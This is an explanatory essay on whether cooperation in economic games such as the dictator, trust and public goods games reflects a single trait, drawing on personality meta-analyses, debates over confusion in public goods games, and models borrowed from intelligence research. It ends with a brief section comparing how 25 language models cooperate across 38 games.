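Adding a game in which giving is free may reveal another division. *Costless and Costly Prosociality* (Ferguson, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that organ donor behaviour was associated with generosity that cost the giver nothing, while charity and volunteering were associated with giving in the dictator game. This pattern may reflect two dispositions, or one trait with two thresholds. In Levine's simple model, anyone whose altruism weight *a* is above zero is generous when giving is free, but giving in the dictator game requires an *a* above 1. One trait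 could therefore produce the same result if people see organ donation as almost no sacrifice.

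## Do the same personality traits predict behaviour in every game?

Personality questionnaires offer another test of whether the games share a trait, and it works even if nobody plays more than one game. Suppose a single factor, *F*, explains everything that a questionnaire trait has in common with the games. Then

trait's correlation with a game = game's loading × trait's correlation with *F*

If a single trait, *F*, underlies cooperation in every game, the ratio between two personality traits' correlations with behaviour should be the same in each game. For example, if *F* correlates with honesty at 0.5 and with forgiveness at 0.25, a game with a loading of 0.6 on *F* should correlate with them at 0.30 and 0.15, and a game with a loading of 0.2 at 0.10 and 0.05. Honesty's correlation is twice forgiveness's in both games. Careless or inconsistent choices don't change this ratio, because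 noise lowers a game's loading and so shrinks both correlations in the same proportion. If the ratio changes from game to game, more than one trait must affect how players behave.

### What 770 studies found

*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 3,523 correlations between personality and behaviour from 770 studies with 152,077 participants. The studies covered 8 broad traits, 43 narrow ones and six games: the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, the prisoner's dilemma, and a commons dilemma, in which players take from a shared resource that partly regrows. More than half of the correlations had never been published, so journals' preference for striking findings affects the results less than usual.

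Averaged across the games, the correlations between personality traits and behaviour range from −0.18 to 0.26. Many traits hardly predict behaviour. Extraversion, for example, has a correlation between −0.03 and 0.03 in every game.

Thielmann and colleagues didn't expect a trait to matter equally everywhere. They argue that a trait shows up in behaviour only where the situation gives it something to act on, which they call an affordance. They identify four:

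- A chance to exploit someone, especially someone who can't retaliate. This brings out unconditional concern for others.
- A chance to reciprocate, by responding to what someone has already done. This brings out conditional concern, such as forgiveness or vengefulness.
- A conflict between short-term and long-term interests, which brings out self-control.
- Dependence on a partner whose choice is still unknown, which brings out beliefs about how kind other people are.

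To predict whether a trait will matter in a game, they go through these steps:

1. If the game has none of the affordances that the trait responds to, predict no correlation.
2. If the relevant affordance is exploitation or reciprocity, check whether the payoffs let players act on the trait's particular motive, such as equality or getting ahead. If they don't, predict no correlation.
3. If the trait involves two motives that favour opposite choices, predict no correlation.
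4. Otherwise, predict a strong or weak correlation, depending on how strong the affordance is.

Narcissism in the ultimatum game shows how the third step works. A narcissist offered 20 of 100 points has a reason to accept, because they want the points, and a reason to refuse, because they hate being 60 points behind. The framework therefore predicts no correlation between narcissism and accepting, and the actual correlation is 0.00.

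### Comparing the games

Readers can check the ratios using the tables published with *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*. Two of the traits below come from HEXACO, a model of personality with six broad traits. Honesty-humility is a tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them and get away with it. HEXACO agreeableness is a tendency to be patient and forgiving with people who behave badly. Agreeableness in the older Big Five model is broader and covers both tendencies. The last trait is a general willingness to trust others.

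| Choice | Main affordances | Honesty-humility | Agreeableness (HEXACO) | Agreeableness (Big Five) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving as dictator | Exploitation | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Making a generous ultimatum offer | Weak exploitation, dependence | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Accepting an ultimatum offer | Reciprocity | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Sending money in the trust game | Weak exploitation, dependence | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
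| Returning money in the trust game | Exploitation, weak reciprocity | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | Exploitation, dependence | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Contributing to a group fund | Exploitation, dependence | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Each correlation is based on data from 1,470 to 14,978 people and is corrected for noise in the questionnaires but not in the games.

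Responses to ultimatum offers clearly don't fit the one-factor pattern. Honesty-humility's correlation with accepting is 0.02, one-thirteenth of its correlation with dictator giving. HEXACO agreeableness correlates about equally with both choices, at 0.11 with dictator giving and 0.12 with accepting (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18). If one factor explained both choices, its correlation with accepting would be about 0.01, shrinking in the same proportion as honesty-humility's. Envious and aggressive people also refuse slightly more often, with correlations of −0.10 and −0.08 with accepting. This fits the earlier evidence that refusals come from resentment or wounded pride.

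Sending money in the trust game is a less obvious exception. Honesty-humility predicts it less than half as well as it predicts dictator giving. Under a one-factor model, the correlation with trait trust should fall similarly, from 0.13 for dictator giving to about 0.05 for sending money, but it rises to 0.16. Senders have to guess how much they will get back, so it makes sense that their beliefs about others matter more here.

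The other choices are closer to a one-factor pattern. If each trait and each game is given an overall strength, the product of the two is within about 0.05 of each of the 24 correlations that don't involve accepting offers. Using the average correlation, 0.12, for all of them would be off by as much as 0.14. Apart from the extra role of beliefs, these results provide little evidence against a common factor in giving, repaying and contributing.

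Some of the affordance framework's predictions also fail. It predicts that trust won't matter in the dictator game, where the giver doesn't depend on anyone, but trusting people give more. HEXACO agreeableness and narrower measures of forgiveness shouldn't matter there either, since the recipient has done nothing that needs forgiving. Yet forgiveness correlates more strongly with dictator giving (0.16) than with accepting ultimatum offers (0.09). A self-reported tendency to return favours correlates only slightly more with returning money in the trust game (0.10) than with dictator giving (0.08). One explanation is that all these questionnaires partly measure general kindness.

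The figures for each game come from different studies, with different participants, payoffs and questionnaires, so some of the differences between rows may have nothing to do with the games.

### A preregistered test

Thielmann and Popov (2022), in *The core tendencies underlying individual differences in prosocial behavior*, planned a direct test of the framework using the Prosocial Personality Project, a large German survey. They gave a sample of 2,649 people in the plan, but Popov and Thielmann (2024) reported 2,479 in the published results, *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*.

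Participants completed questionnaires on 21 traits and, weeks later, played one game for real money. Some were senders or returners in a trust game, and others contributed to a group fund. Another group played a volunteer's dilemma, in which at least one of four people has to give up €2 or no one gets anything. The rest played a "spite game", which is like the ultimatum game except that a responder who refuses an offer keeps their own share and only the proposer loses money.

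Popov and Thielmann used bifactor models to extract what the traits in each of four classes had in common, and called the results "core tendencies". They predicted that each one would matter most in two of the six roles. Four of these eight predicted relationships were statistically significant:

- Concern for others predicted sending money in the trust game.
- Conditional concern predicted returning it.
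- Positive beliefs about others predicted both sending money and contributing to the fund.

None of the eight explained more than 1.8% of the variance in behaviour, below the 2.5% that Popov and Thielmann had said they would regard as meaningful. Self-control did not predict behaviour in any of the games.

The framework also implies that each tendency should predict behaviour better in its own two roles than in the other four. Popov and Thielmann tested this in 32 comparisons, and one was significant. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two.

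The test was too weak to refute the framework or to show that a single general trait would do better. With about 400 people per role, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between two correlations only if the difference was at least 0.17, and few correlations between personality and game behaviour are even that large.

In the questionnaires, the general factor for conditional concern accounted for 90% of the variance shared by the items about returning harm, but only 6% of that shared by the items about returning favours. So even when people describe themselves, repaying kindness and taking revenge hardly seem to belong to the same trait.

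### Politeness and compassion

In *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016), the same people played several closely matched games, which avoided the problem of comparing different studies. The study also split Big Five agreeableness into politeness (a tendency to respect others, follow social norms and restrain aggression) and compassion (emotional concern for other people).

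In the dictator games, participants divided $10. In the "generosity games", they always received $5 themselves and chose how much the other person got, from nothing to $10. Giving cost them nothing, but if they gave more than $5, they ended up with less than the other person. Participants played each game with a partner they knew nothing about, one who had just helped them, and one who had just cost them a larger payment.

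The first study had 304 American participants and used imaginary money. The second had 256 and used real money, with the amounts cut to a tenth. The table shows the correlations for games in which participants knew nothing about their partner.

| Trait | Dictator game, imaginary money | Dictator game, real money | Free giving, imaginary money | Free giving, real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
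| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Politeness | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Compassion | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The clearest result is that honesty-humility predicts giving only when giving costs the giver money. People with low scores kept more money in the dictator game, but when they would get $5 whatever they chose, they gave as much as everybody else. They seem greedier than other people but not more spiteful.

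Zhao and colleagues conclude that politeness, not compassion, predicts generosity across all the games, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the ordinary dictator game, the two traits predicted giving about equally well in both studies. The traits differed mainly in the real-money generosity games, where, among equally polite people, the more compassionate gave less. Zhao and colleagues had expected the opposite, and this result didn't appear in the first study. In that study, politeness was a significant predictor only after they took gender into account.

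No personality trait consistently predicted how strongly people reciprocated. With real money, dictators gave an average of $3.74 out of $10 (in the game's original amounts) to a partner who had helped them and $3.20 to one they knew nothing about. Few people retaliated against partners who had cost them money, perhaps because missing out on a bonus did them little harm. Dictators gave these partners an average of $3.28.

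The study also found that, with real money, women gave more than men as dictators ($3.79 against $3.13), but men gave more in the generosity game, where giving was free ($7.57 against $6.45). This is harder to reconcile with a single trait, because if one factor raised both kinds of giving, a group with a higher average on that factor should give more in both games. Women may care more about equality, which favours a larger gift in the dictator game but a gift of exactly $5 in the generosity game.

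These data also help explain why HEXACO agreeableness predicts dictator giving in the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues. Agreeableness correlated with honesty-humility at 0.19 in the first study and 0.31 in the second. Honesty-humility correlates with dictator giving at 0.26, so this overlap alone would give agreeableness a correlation with giving of about 0.05 to 0.08. That is about half or more of the 0.11 found in the meta-analysis.

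### Is there a single dark trait?

In 2018, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler similarly proposed that narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to manipulate people) and other "dark" traits share a common core. Thielmann and colleagues say their evidence suggests that this core involves harming others as well as a lack of kindness.

Machiavellianism looks roughly like the opposite of honesty-humility. It correlates at −0.20 with giving in the dictator game, returning money in the trust game and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but at only −0.02 with accepting ultimatum offers. We would expect this pattern if the kind and dark traits were opposite ends of one dimension.

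Narcissism fits the idea of a common core less well. Its correlation with dictator giving is −0.16, nearly as strong as Machiavellianism's, but its correlation with contributions to a group fund is −0.01, compared with −0.13 for Machiavellianism. If both traits affected behaviour only through a common core, narcissism's correlation with contributions should be about −0.10, well outside its confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.04. Perhaps narcissists like to be seen contributing. But the estimate for Machiavellianism is imprecise, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.

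A common core among questionnaires doesn't establish a common factor among games. People who agree with one unpleasant statement about themselves may agree with many others, so questionnaires could show a strong dark core even if greed, revenge and spite affected different choices. Most standard games don't separate these motives well. A dictator who gives nothing may want the money or may want the other person to have none. These two motives can be separated when giving costs the dictator nothing, and in that case people low in honesty-humility behaved like everyone else. So if the dark core does include a desire to harm people, it can't simply be low honesty-humility.

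### How much can such small correlations show?

A correlation of 0.26 seems small for a trait that is supposed to be about treating people fairly, and it is 0.23 without the correction for noise in the questionnaire. With a correlation of 0.23, the more honest and humble of two randomly chosen people would give more in the dictator game about 57% of the time.

But the dictator game is a noisy measure. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the game's reliability estimates what the correlation would be without that noise. Thielmann and colleagues cite research that puts the reliability of behaviour within a game at about 0.7 to 0.8, but the two Norwegian dictator games, played four months apart, correlated at only 0.25. The table shows how much the corrected correlation depends on which reliability figure is right.

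| Reliability of the dictator game | Corrected correlation with honesty-humility | Share of stable differences in giving explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 27% |

Noise therefore makes the observed correlation between a tenth and a half smaller than the true one. Even on the most favourable assumption, honesty-humility explains only slightly more than a quarter of the stable differences between people.

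A questionnaire that measured the common factor perfectly would correlate with a single decision at no more than about 0.5, because the usual correlations of 0.2 to 0.25 between cooperative choices imply loadings of 0.45 to 0.5 on that factor. Honesty-humility's correlation with behaviour averages 0.19 across dictator giving, both trust game roles, the prisoner's dilemma and the group fund. If that link runs entirely through the common factor, honesty-humility correlates with the factor at about 0.4, and would correlate with a person's average over four such decisions at about 0.29, about 50% higher than with one decision.

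Another comparison suggests that a correlation of 0.26 isn't bad for a questionnaire. Social value orientation is the weight people give to others' payoffs. Researchers usually measure it with a series of dictator games, as Popov and Thielmann point out, yet it correlates with ordinary dictator giving at only 0.32.

Openness to experience, which covers curiosity and imagination, has no obvious connection to any of the affordances, and Thielmann and colleagues predicted that it wouldn't matter. Yet it correlates at 0.04 to 0.08 with all seven choices in the table of games, including accepting ultimatum offers. Education, understanding of the rules or the way people fill in questionnaires might produce correlations this small. So a correlation as small as 0.07 between agreeableness and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be statistically significant without being evidence of a cooperative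 trait. Nearly 96% of the correlations in the meta-analysis rely on people's descriptions of themselves, although the ratings by friends and relatives in the Miami study suggest that self-flattery isn't the whole explanation.

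## Why do cooperative choices correlate at all?

People who are generous in one game tend to be a little more generous in others, and their friends rate them as slightly kinder. The obvious explanation is that some people are simply more cooperative. But at least three different arrangements would produce the same correlations:

- One common cause: each person has some general inclination to help others, and it affects every choice.
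- Overlapping processes: choices depend on many separate things, such as expectations and habits, and any two games depend on some of the same ones.
- Shared method: researchers run all the games in a similar way, and people differ in how they respond to it.

### How a factor can appear without a cause

Intelligence researchers have argued for a century about a similar question, why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman's explanation was a single general intelligence, known as *g*. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative, the sampling model, in which each test draws on many small mental processes and two tests correlate because they share some of them.

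Suppose a person's choice in a game is the sum of ten independent processes, each with a variance of 1, and two games share four of these processes. Choices in each game have a variance of 10, and the covariance between choices in the two games is 4, so they correlate at 4/10, or 0.4.

A general factor can appear even if no process affects all the games. Suppose there are four games, and each pair shares three processes that the other two games don't use. Each game also has one process of its own, for a total of ten. If the processes are independent and have equal weight, every correlation between games is 3/10, and a one-factor model fits perfectly, with a loading of 0.55 for each game. Yet no process affects more than two games, so the factor doesn't correspond to any process in the players' heads.

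Games would also correlate if each used a random set of processes from a large pool. A game that uses a proportion *p* of the pool would have an expected loading of √*p*. With a pool of 25 processes, a game that uses 16 would have a loading of 0.8, one that uses 4 would have a loading of 0.4, and the two would correlate at about 0.32. A high loading would then mean that a game draws on many processes, not that it measures kindness especially purely.

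Abilities may also correlate because they help one another grow. A good vocabulary makes reasoning easier, for example, and reasoning helps people learn words. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) introduced this idea, called mutualism, and van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare it with *g* and the sampling model. In their equations each ability grows along an S-shaped curve until it settles. If every ability has the same influence, *c*, on every other, it settles at

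own limit + *c* × the sum of the other abilities' levels

The limits differ from person to person but are unrelated across abilities, so nobody is generally gifted to begin with. With two abilities whose limits vary equally, the correlation between the final levels is

2*c*/(1 + *c*²)

If two abilities each influence the other with a strength of 0.1, their correlation is 0.20. If four abilities all influence one another at that strength, each pair has a correlation of 0.27. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that equal mutual influences imply exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

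Cooperative habits could plausibly develop in the same way. Somebody who shares may attract reliable friends, learn from them that trusting people is worthwhile, and so get more chances to return favours. Weak influences of this kind would be enough to produce the correlations of 0.2 to 0.25 typical of cooperative choices.

All three accounts of intelligence are still disputed. Critics of *g* say that researchers still don't agree on what it is. Critics of the sampling model say that some clearly related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly, although van der Maas and colleagues doubt that such findings are robust. Mutualism seems to imply that correlations strengthen during childhood, but the psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that *g* is stable from about age three.

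### Which processes might the games share?

Cooperative choices in economic games may correlate because they depend on some of the same factors. Besides concern for others, the main candidates are beliefs about what other people will do, a tendency to follow norms, and the ability to read the payoffs correctly. The table shows roughly which choices depend on which factors.

| Choice | Concern for others | Beliefs about others | Norms | Reading the payoffs |
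|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving as dictator | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Sending money in the trust game | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| Returning money in the trust game | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Contributing to a group fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The norms column partly follows McAuliffe and colleagues, who argue that people disapprove of those who fail to repay trust but only mildly of those who decline to trust. The beliefs column fits the finding that generally trusting people differ most from others in sending money and contributing to a fund.

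If processes overlap in this way, giving and returning should be more closely related than sending and returning, even though sending and returning are part of the same game. In the Miami study, the noise-corrected correlations were 0.56 between giving and returning and 0.47 between sending and returning. This order matches the prediction, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

The effects of overlapping processes on a correlation can also cancel out. Caring about other people's earnings should make a person give more and punish less, while taking norms seriously should make them give more and punish more. If people differ in both ways, giving and punishing could be uncorrelated, as most studies find, even though both processes affect both choices.

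### Could it be confusion?

One possible explanation is that some people misread the payoffs. Someone who misunderstands a public goods game may contribute in the hope of making money. If the same people misunderstand several games, their choices will correlate across those games whether or not they care about anyone else.

One test is to replace the other players with computers, so that contributions benefit no one else. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) found that people divide into conditional cooperators and free riders when they play with computers, just as they do with humans. How people played with computers also correlated with how they played with humans. Those who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

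*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test with 845 people in Lausanne. Participants stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, once when those members were humans and once when they were computers that chose at random. On average, they contributed 34% of their money with humans and 30% with computers. Someone who cares only about fairness should match the humans' contributions and give the computers nothing, but only 7% of participants did this.

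In a separate experiment for *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (2022), Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked 616 people whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible should consider the others' contributions. The answer is no, because each point contributed returns only 0.4 points whatever the others do. Only 25% answered correctly. Of the rest, 86% had contributed to a fund shared with computers before the main game, compared with 69% of those who answered correctly.

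Those two percentages correspond to a correlation of about 0.20 between misunderstanding the game and contributing to computers. When participants faced the computers again after nine rounds with people, the gap was wider (77% against 49%) and the correlation was about 0.27. If misunderstanding affected choices in two games this strongly and was the only thing linking them, the choices would correlate at only 0.04 to 0.07. The real effect may be larger, because one multiple-choice question is a crude measure of understanding. But for misunderstanding alone to produce a correlation of 0.2 between the games, it would have to correlate with each choice at about 0.45.

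Burton-Chellew and Guérin also varied what players learned after each round. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% when players saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% when they saw only what the others had contributed. The larger fall among players who saw only their earnings suggests that contributions decline because players learn that giving less earns them more, rather than because others disappoint them. Burton-Chellew and West reach the same conclusion from 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

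The main challenge to the confusion explanation comes from *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave participants extra training and required them to pass a quiz before playing. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and by the researchers' own measure at most 4% still misunderstood the game. The researchers suggest that people who contribute to computers may be following a social norm.

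Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in the second of these experiments still failed the question that Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had used. That question asked whether the best contribution depends on what the others do. Wang and colleagues instead asked how much a selfish player should contribute if the others have put in 30 units. A person could correctly answer "zero" to Wang and colleagues' question and still believe that their own contribution can influence the others within the same round.

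In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that the training experiments had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. In *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024), Wang and colleagues maintain that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told 45 students that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. These students still contributed 8.0 of their 20 points on average, compared with 9.2 among 48 students who read the usual instructions. The difference wasn't significant, but the study could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.8 points or more, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. The informed students' average is better evidence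 that ignorance of the selfish option doesn't explain all contributions, because the instructions had just described that option, although some students may not have taken it in.

Confusion probably inflates contributions to group funds, and it may account for some of the correlation between the more complicated games. It doesn't explain dictator giving well, because anyone can see that money given away is gone. Yet dictator giving correlates with fund contributions about as well as most cooperative choices correlate with one another. It would be useful to test whether dictator giving predicts contributions to a fund shared with humans better than contributions to one shared with computers. If it predicts both equally well, concern for other people's earnings can't explain the link between the two games.

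### What the laboratory contributes

Every participant plays with windfall money and anonymous partners while a researcher watches, so these conditions create a correlation between games only if people respond to them differently. For example, some people may worry more than others about looking stingy to the researcher, which would raise their giving in every game.

Features of the experiment do seem to affect how much people share. McAuliffe and colleagues cite several experiments in which sharing fell considerably when people could keep the money without the experimenter or the recipient finding out. They also cite evidence that people in dictator games share partly because they don't feel the money is rightfully theirs.

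Suppose each game loads 0.33 on a broad cooperative trait and 0.33 on a narrow sensitivity to the laboratory. Two games would then correlate at 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.22, which is typical, but only half of that would come from the trait. Data from the games alone can't show how much comes from each. The game-specific factor in the reanalysis of the study by Böckler and colleagues presents the same difficulty.

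High correlations between games may even be a warning sign. Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel found an average correlation of 0.22 across seven games and concluded that personality has little effect on cooperation. McAuliffe and colleagues disagree. They argue that measures of a broad trait should differ from one another, and that psychologists who design questionnaires recommend an average correlation of only 0.15 to 0.20 for such measures. The 18 decisions in their own study had an average correlation of 0.51, so they doubted that the games would predict anything outside the laboratory.

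### Friends' ratings and the second visit

The Miami study is the most direct attempt to find out how much of the correlation comes from the setting. A single factor could not explain participants' decisions in the dictator and trust games, so McAuliffe and colleagues compared the general factor from their bifactor model with questionnaires that participants and people who knew them had filled in.

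Taken separately, the games were poor predictors of the traits they are supposed to measure. Giving in the dictator game correlated with altruism at only 0.04 in self-reports and 0.03 in ratings by people who knew the participants. Sending money was also weakly related to trust (0.10 and 0.03). Returning money correlated with trustworthiness at 0.22 in others' ratings but only 0.02 in self-reports. The general factor was a better predictor, and the table shows how its correlations changed when 200 participants came back for a second session.

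| Questionnaire | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, own description | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Altruism, rated by others | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Trust, own description | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust, rated by others | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness, own description | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trustworthiness, rated by others | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Five of the six correlations were significant in the first session, all except the one with people's own trustworthiness, but only one was significant in the second. Those counts exaggerate the loss, since the average correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.12. The second sample was also smaller, and going by the standard errors from the first session, only three or four of the six would have been significant even if the correlations had not changed. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because McAuliffe and colleagues report that the correlation with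 self-described trust fell significantly.

One suggestion is that people learned between sessions that the laboratory doesn't reward cooperation the way everyday life does. People usually benefit from looking cooperative, so they get into the habit of sharing and bring it to the first session. By the second, they have noticed that nobody rewards them for it. The averages fit this account. Dictator giving fell from 36% to 29% of the money available, returns in the trust game fell from 42% to 36%, and donations of winnings to three charities fell from 54% to 38%. Sending money in the trust game, which can be profitable, hardly changed (50% and 49%).

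People's choices were fairly stable between sessions, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71. If choices in the second session were related to the questionnaires only through what carried over from the first, their average correlation with the questionnaires should be about 0.14 (the first session's 0.21 multiplied by about 0.65). The actual figure was 0.12. So the changes in people's play between sessions seem to have had little to do with how cooperative they are elsewhere, as we would expect if they were learning about the laboratory.

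McAuliffe and colleagues conclude that the correlations between games are "not reducible to the games' shared situational features". Ratings by friends and relatives support this, since the raters weren't in the laboratory and answered only after the sessions were over.

How much of the general factor is a broad trait is another matter, and the published correlations allow a rough estimate. People's descriptions of their own trustworthiness correlated at 0.36 with ratings by others. Suppose a broad trait is the only thing that connects the games, the self-descriptions and the ratings. Each correlation is then the product of two loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the games and dividing by the third gives the share of the general factor's variance that comes from the trait:

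0.14 × 0.33 / 0.36 = 0.13

The same calculation gives 0.11 for altruism and 0.13 for trust, so in the first session only about an eighth of the general factor was a broad trait that friends and relatives could also see. In the second session, the estimates range from zero to 0.11. All these estimates may be too low, because people and their friends may agree for reasons unrelated to cooperativeness. Even if the true share were twice the first session's estimate, about three-quarters of the general factor would reflect something narrower, such as a view about how to divide windfalls with strangers.

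### Do the games predict behaviour outside the laboratory?

If the games measure a broad trait, they should also predict who helps in ordinary life. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested this in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. Participants came to a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done each of 20 kind acts, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, and on the way out they encountered one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone.

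The games did not significantly predict either the staged or the past behaviour. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also classified 26 earlier comparisons between games and behaviour in the field. Seven found a significant correlation, 14 had mixed results and five found none. They warn that published studies probably overstate how well games predict behaviour, because positive results are easier to publish.

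The result for past behaviour contradicts the Miami study less than it seems to. Both studies used the same 20-item questionnaire. In the Miami study, none of the three game decisions significantly predicted scores on it alone (correlations of 0.04 to 0.15). Only the general factor did, with a correlation of 0.20.

A single staged situation is also a very noisy test. If a game has a loading of 0.47 on a broad trait, as a typical correlation of 0.22 between games implies, and one act of helping has a loading of 0.3, the two would correlate at 0.14. A study would need about 400 people in each situation to detect this reliably. McAuliffe and colleagues make a similar point, that a narrow measure should predict behaviour only in situations like the one it was taken in. *Lab Measures of Other-Regarding Preferences Can Predict Some Related on-the-Job Behaviour* (2015) reports more success in predicting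 behaviour on a comparable task at work.

But this defence limits what the games can be used for. If games predict good deeds only when many of each are combined, a researcher who runs one dictator game learns very little about how the participants treat people elsewhere.

### Practice in one game changes play in others

Most of the evidence so far is correlational. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tried to change people's cooperativeness by randomly assigning them to environments where cooperation was or was not profitable.

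All participants first played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the cooperative environment, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, so players had a reason to keep their partner's goodwill. In the other environment, the chance was only 1/8 and the reward for exploiting a cooperative partner was higher (6 units instead of 5, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation). The researchers gave this second group more starting money to make up for lower earnings. Then everyone played public goods, trust, dictator and ultimatum games once each.

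People from the cooperative environment were substantially more prosocial in these games. They gave more even in the dictator game, where it doesn't matter what the other person is likely to do, and this held in an online version where the recipient had taken no part in the earlier games. A larger recent study, *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2,118 people in its second experiment), reports that habits also carry over from playing with bots to playing with humans.

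Peysakhovich and Rand's first experiment had 96 participants, but they assigned whole sessions to an environment, with only three sessions of each kind, so anything odd about one session could affect the result. The online version makes this less of a worry for dictator giving than for the other games.

The result fits mutualism because cooperating in one setting led people to cooperate in others. A fixed common cause would not predict this. Thermometers in the same room agree because they all respond to its temperature, but holding a match to one doesn't change the others. A common cause could still explain the result if the repeated games changed the trait itself, but a trait that can shift within an hour is hard to reconcile with a stable phenotype.

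A second experiment, with 122 people, makes a single cause still less likely. People from the cooperative environment were also more willing to punish selfishness on behalf of a third person. When Chierchia and colleagues put people in a caring mood, however, generosity rose without any increase in punishment. If the cooperative choices had one cause, any intervention that worked through it should change the same behaviours, but only the cooperative environment increased punishment as well as giving. That requires at least two processes, perhaps a norm of cooperation and a concern for others.

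Still, an experiment that moves several choices together doesn't show why people already differ. Van der Maas and colleagues warn against confusing these two questions. In chess, for example, hours of practice may explain why one player beats another but reveal almost nothing about how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, habits may change cooperation in every game even if most of the existing differences between people have other causes.

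### How to tell the explanations apart

The most informative interventions would hold one process constant and measure how the correlations change. In the example with ten processes, two games correlate at 0.4 because they share four. Suppose one of the four is a belief about what other people will do, and researchers remove its effect by telling everyone what the others have chosen. The covariance drops from 4 to 3 and each variance from 10 to 9, so the correlation falls to 0.33. If beliefs affected only one of the two games, removing their effect would reduce noise and raise the correlation to 0.42. The one-cause theory treats beliefs as noise, so it predicts a rise, while the overlap theory predicts a fall for any two games that both depend on beliefs.

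Observing people in settings that differ from the laboratory in several ways at once would test whether games correlate because they share a method. For example, people could divide their own earnings with people they know and will meet again. Researchers would also need to observe each person many times. If everything the games have in common is a broad trait, then with the loadings used above for games and helping, an average over four games should correlate at about 0.51 with an average over ten acts of helping. If the broad trait makes up only an eighth of what the games have in common, the correlation should be about 0.18. A few hundred people would be enough to distinguish these two correlations.

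Ratings by other people are easier to collect, but participants in Miami chose their own raters. Almost all the raters were friends, relatives or partners, and each participant had only about two on average. People who are fond of someone tend to describe them as kind, which leaves less variation for the games to predict. McAuliffe and colleagues recommend also asking people who have been in conflict with the participant, who would have seen how the participant behaves when cooperating is hard.

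## Do AI models that cooperate in one game cooperate in others?

AI models that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma usually contribute to group funds too, and the least cooperative model in the largest comparison was also the least trusting. But a model's generosity in the dictator game is a poor predictor of its behavior in other games, and punishment seems to follow a different pattern. There is much less evidence than for people, because most studies report how much each model cooperates but don't correlate the scores across games.

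### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, covers 826,990 decisions made by 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games. Before each choice, a model read the rules and the history of earlier rounds as text. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this at the start. The options appeared in random order and were labeled with random letters, such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" couldn't influence the choice.

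Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies, five times in each combination. Nine stronger models played only against the fixed strategies, once each. In the prisoner's dilemma, these strategies included always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

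| Type of behaviour | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Coordination (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Strategic depth (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Competitiveness (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.38 |

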